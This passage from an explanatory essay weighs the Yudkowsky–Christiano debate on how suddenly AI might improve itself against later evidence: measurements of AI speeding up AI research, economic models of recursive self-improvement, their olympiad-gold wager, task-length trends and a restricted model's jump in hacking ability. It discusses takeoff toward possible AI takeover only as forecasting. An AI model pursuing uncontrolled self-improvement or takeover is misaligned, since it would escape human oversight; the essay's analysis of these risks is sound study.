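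Another commenter pointed out that the pile is also simpler than AI in one respect. The factor by which neutrons multiply depends mainly on the uranium and how the builders arrange it. In self-improvement, the growing intelligence also helps set the factor, which could therefore rise as AI improves or fall as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

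Recent measurements test Christiano's premise that AI far too weak to take over already makes research faster. The earliest evidence came from a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. Experienced programmers in early 2025 were about 20% slower with AI tools but believed they were about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment, many developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) therefore called the new data unreliable, but thought the tools probably helped more than they had a year earlier.

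In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The earlier trial is a good reason to treat these estimates with caution, and METR's own staff gave the lowest ones.

AI companies have reported larger changes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code output per person in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, estimated what this might mean for research productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes the researcher about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. He lowered this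 to roughly 2.5 because AI code can be wordy and some of it is barely useful.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so overall progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. By one rule of thumb Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic described its speedup as "well short of" a doubling and said that it came mainly from engineering and less from research judgment. In the simple model above, the crossover corresponds to a doubling in the speed of progress, and Kwa's figures put Anthropic not far from that by mid-2026.

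These numbers support Christiano's view on early value. AI was speeding up research well over an hour before any takeover, and the gains grew over many months. The numbers are weaker evidence about AI that does research without people. The Decoder reports a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models, working alone from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 each, added only small improvements.

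A threshold may remain in research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste and expresses the result as a compute multiplier, roughly the computing power that better choices save. The multiplier of one Claude model, Opus 5.0, rose across four settings that used increasing amounts of computation. The rise looks gradual, although the last gain, a factor of 1.38, was too uncertain to rule out no gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, AI could do most of the routine work for years, and progress could still speed up abruptly when its judgment improved.

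Economists have also estimated how close AI research is to its own equivalent of a factor of 1, the point at which better algorithms speed up discovery enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, to sustain the acceleration. The paper roughly estimates that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising.

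By that estimate, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs to produce Christiano's series of ever shorter doublings on its own. If so, AI could reach the crossover point without setting off those doublings, unless companies kept adding chips and people. The estimate relies on self-reported productivity and is very uncertain. It may also be out of date, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

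Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the rest of the economy barely changes. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. In 2021, Christiano described a similar scenario as the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In it, AI completely replaced human researchers, though earlier systems had no physical economic impact. He thought this unlikely but coherent. AI would still overtake researchers at about their own speed, as he argued, but most people outside the laboratories would see the sudden change that Yudkowsky expected.

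## What the two men forecast and what happened

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for disagreements that would be settled within a few years, and found very few. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments on the debate that both men would predict the next few years by extending straight-line trends. Their forecasts therefore differ mainly just before the end of the world, too late for a correct forecast to be of much use.

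Christiano thought they were in different positions, because his view also gave better forecasts of ordinary events. He offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky answered that he cared less about quantities such as investment in chip companies, and that it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that something had not surprised him.

Christiano wanted a batch of small disagreements. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, the ratio is about 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. A few such batches would have been informative, but the two men settled on numbers for only one clear disagreement.

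### Go, Atari and crowded fields

They also argued about the past. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought this had surprised people who believed Hanson's arguments. Christiano called AlphaGo very unsurprising in one comment, but he later estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed this to low investment, since few people had worked on Go programs before and a well-funded team could make a decade's progress at once. The case is good evidence that AI can improve suddenly, but only in a field that had received little investment.

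The other case came up in the last logged conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky. EfficientZero, a new system, had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had reached higher scores, but it had needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that replayed past frames. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, seemed to straightforwardly falsify Christiano's view.

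EfficientZero's gain was smaller than it first appeared. The researcher Gwern Branwen guessed that the data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but he thought the field had already improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain did not greatly surprise him. EfficientZero also largely combined two existing methods, MuZero's search method and a better way of predicting the game that a small academic group had published. If DeepMind had made a similar effort on the same problem and failed, Christiano would have given a new team only a 10 to 20% chance of big progress.

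Yudkowsky conceded that he found it just as hard to name a future event that would test his own view, which implies that most of the future is unpredictable. He also complained, fairly, that if EfficientZero proves little because nobody earns money from Atari, then many of the smooth benchmark graphs that seem to favour Christiano also prove little, since most of those benchmarks weren't profitable either.

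Christiano argued that large jumps are typically rare in crowded fields, where people have invested so much money and effort that they have already taken the easy large gains. He added that a field worth a lot of money usually becomes crowded. He expected AI research to be far more crowded by the time it transformed the world than language modelling was in 2021. A major AI application that came from a clever insight in a neglected field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be a crucial ingredient for robots.

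Yudkowsky thought the last step to general AI might well come from a neglected area of research, as EfficientZero had. So far, Christiano seems to have been right about where progress comes from, because the strongest systems of 2026 descend from large language models, which attract enormous investment. But this doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the last step.

### The olympiad wager

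They did put numbers on one disagreement, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024. He suspected that automated theorem-proving would advance once someone found something like the trick behind AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at 1%, then perhaps 2%, and the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI able to win gold would exist by the end of 2025.

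Christiano doubled his figure to 8% after looking at the problems for the first time. He found that machines could probably solve several types by brute force, and that one year's contest might happen to include enough of those for a gold medal. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the final terms. An AI built before the contest had to win gold under the normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and neither man would get credit for a silver or bronze. Yudkowsky did not revise his number, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

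Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Yudkowsky gave no number for this forecast.

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). One of them, AlphaProof, used AlphaZero's search algorithm, much as Yudkowsky had guessed. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems also spent up to three days on some problems, so they would have broken the time limit even if they had scored gold.

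AlphaProof also solved problem 6, which only five students solved. Under Christiano's rule, however, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Neither system solved problem 3, so the result did not contradict his second forecast.

The gold scores came in July 2025. Google DeepMind's new system solved five of the six problems perfectly, Luong and Lockhart report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). It worked in ordinary language from the official questions, within the time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI did not officially enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), but tested an experimental model on the same questions. Three former medallists graded each proof, and the company's announcement, reproduced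 in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, also reports five problems solved. Both systems scored 35 points, which was the gold cut-off according to the IMO's *Results* page.

Before the contest, Christiano had listed his conditions for conceding in a comment that appears on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. It could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. He would allow no partial credit but would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Five complete solutions in the allotted time met these conditions. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's 2022 post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

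Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not confirm which methods and how much computing power the companies had used, or whether people had helped. Christiano had decided in advance to give companies the benefit of the doubt on later adjustments if they made their attempt within a week and showed no sign of cheating.

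Neither system solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. So he lost on gold, but AI did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given a 4% chance of happening. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the outcome less than clear-cut because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem.

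The final figures give these likelihood ratios for gold:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 1 |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.1 in Christiano's favour | 0.13 |

A bit is one doubling of the odds. If the bet is a fair test of the two men's views, somebody who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance. The bet probably isn't a fair test, though. A commenter suggested raising the odds by about 5% instead of doubling them, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Christiano's first figure, 4%, would have quadrupled the odds. He revised it within the same week, before any new AI results, so the change reflects a closer look at olympiad problems rather than at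 AI.

Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, but his 16% was bold for the time. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for the year an AI would win gold, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over those four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

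The wager measured speed, and Christiano had said in advance that they would learn little from it about continuous progress in crowded fields, because investment in theorem-proving had been low and there was practically no trend to extrapolate. He still planned to raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50% if AI won gold, and by somewhat less if it won only in some years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He thought an early win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors matter more than gradual scaling.

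The result can be read as either sudden or gradual. The best score rose only from 28 to 35 in a year. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. However, the 2024 systems were specialised and worked in formal languages, whereas OpenAI described its 2025 system as a general language model. Noam Brown, who worked on it, said the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI and came from an idea few had believed in. That sounds like Yudkowsky's account of discovery. But two companies reached the same score within days of each other, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

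### The other forecasts

Most of their other predictions were rough guesses, and several lack an agreed test.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants earn little at first, then double their revenue each year (Christiano) | Revenue grew faster | Mainly speed |
| Live machine translation in 2024 is about as good as a strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible (Christiano's median) | Roughly right, but with no agreed test | Speed |
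| Tesla has self-driving cars in 2024 (Christiano, one in three) | No; drivers still had to supervise | Speed |
| World output grows by 10% in a year before the end (more likely on Christiano's view) | Unresolved; growth is still about 3% | Suddenness |
| Somebody spends $10 trillion on training one AI (more likely on Christiano's view, according to Yudkowsky) | Unresolved | Neither |

Coding assistants grew much faster than Christiano expected. If they had earned $50 million in 2021, the yearly doubling he forecast would have brought them to $800 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its assistant Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. This supports Christiano's belief that AI becomes valuable well before it can take over. But if revenue can grow that quickly, an outsider watching the economy may get less warning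 than his forecast implied.

Yudkowsky and Christiano hardly disagreed about translation. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 must understand text well enough to put really good translation within reach, even if people kept failing to notice. Christiano expected it to come from the boring approach of training a large language model and then refining it on translated text. He guessed that Google would keep a fairly large lead, but by 2024 general chatbots from several companies could translate well. Good machine translation in 2024 fits both forecasts, so it doesn't help decide between their views on takeoff.

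World growth is the most useful forecast to compare, because Christiano expects large economic effects before AI could end the world and Yudkowsky does not. It is also the hardest to settle. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. He suggested paying out once the end of the world looked too close to allow four more years of growth, and admitted that this was unsatisfying. Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against either man yet, because Yudkowsky predicted it and the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano forecast can still begin later.

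Yudkowsky had suggested that in Christiano's world, someone might spend $10 trillion on one model and ordinary programmers might earn $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger from AI, so these were poor tests of his view.

### Recent tests of smoothness

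METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) comes closer to testing suddenness. METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and found the task length at which each AI succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. Progress sped up, but no single model was years ahead of the trend.

Even the olympiad result fits the trend on METR's graph. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, and David White, a mathematician Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that the graph had AI solving problems of about that length around then. Christiano predicted this kind of steady, accelerating progress. But Yudkowsky also expects straight-line trends to continue until near the end, so this evidence is probably about equally likely under both men's views.

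AI has progressed faster in research mathematics than that trend would suggest. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was obviously not clearly on the horizon, and that research problems take months or years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). If the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every four months, it would have grown from an hour and a half to only 24 hours in those sixteen months. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks are mostly software and Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is strong evidence of fast progress, and some evidence that AI's ability in one field can far exceed a general trend.

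Hacking ability provides a cleaner measurement. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

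This result does measure suddenness, and it slightly favours Christiano. AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of trend in a field with little investment, while Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in a very crowded one. However, the same lead represents a larger gain when progress is faster. If an ability doubles every seven months, a seven-month lead is a twofold gain. If it doubles every four months, the same lead is a 3.4-fold gain, close to the fourfold gain that started the argument over EfficientZero.
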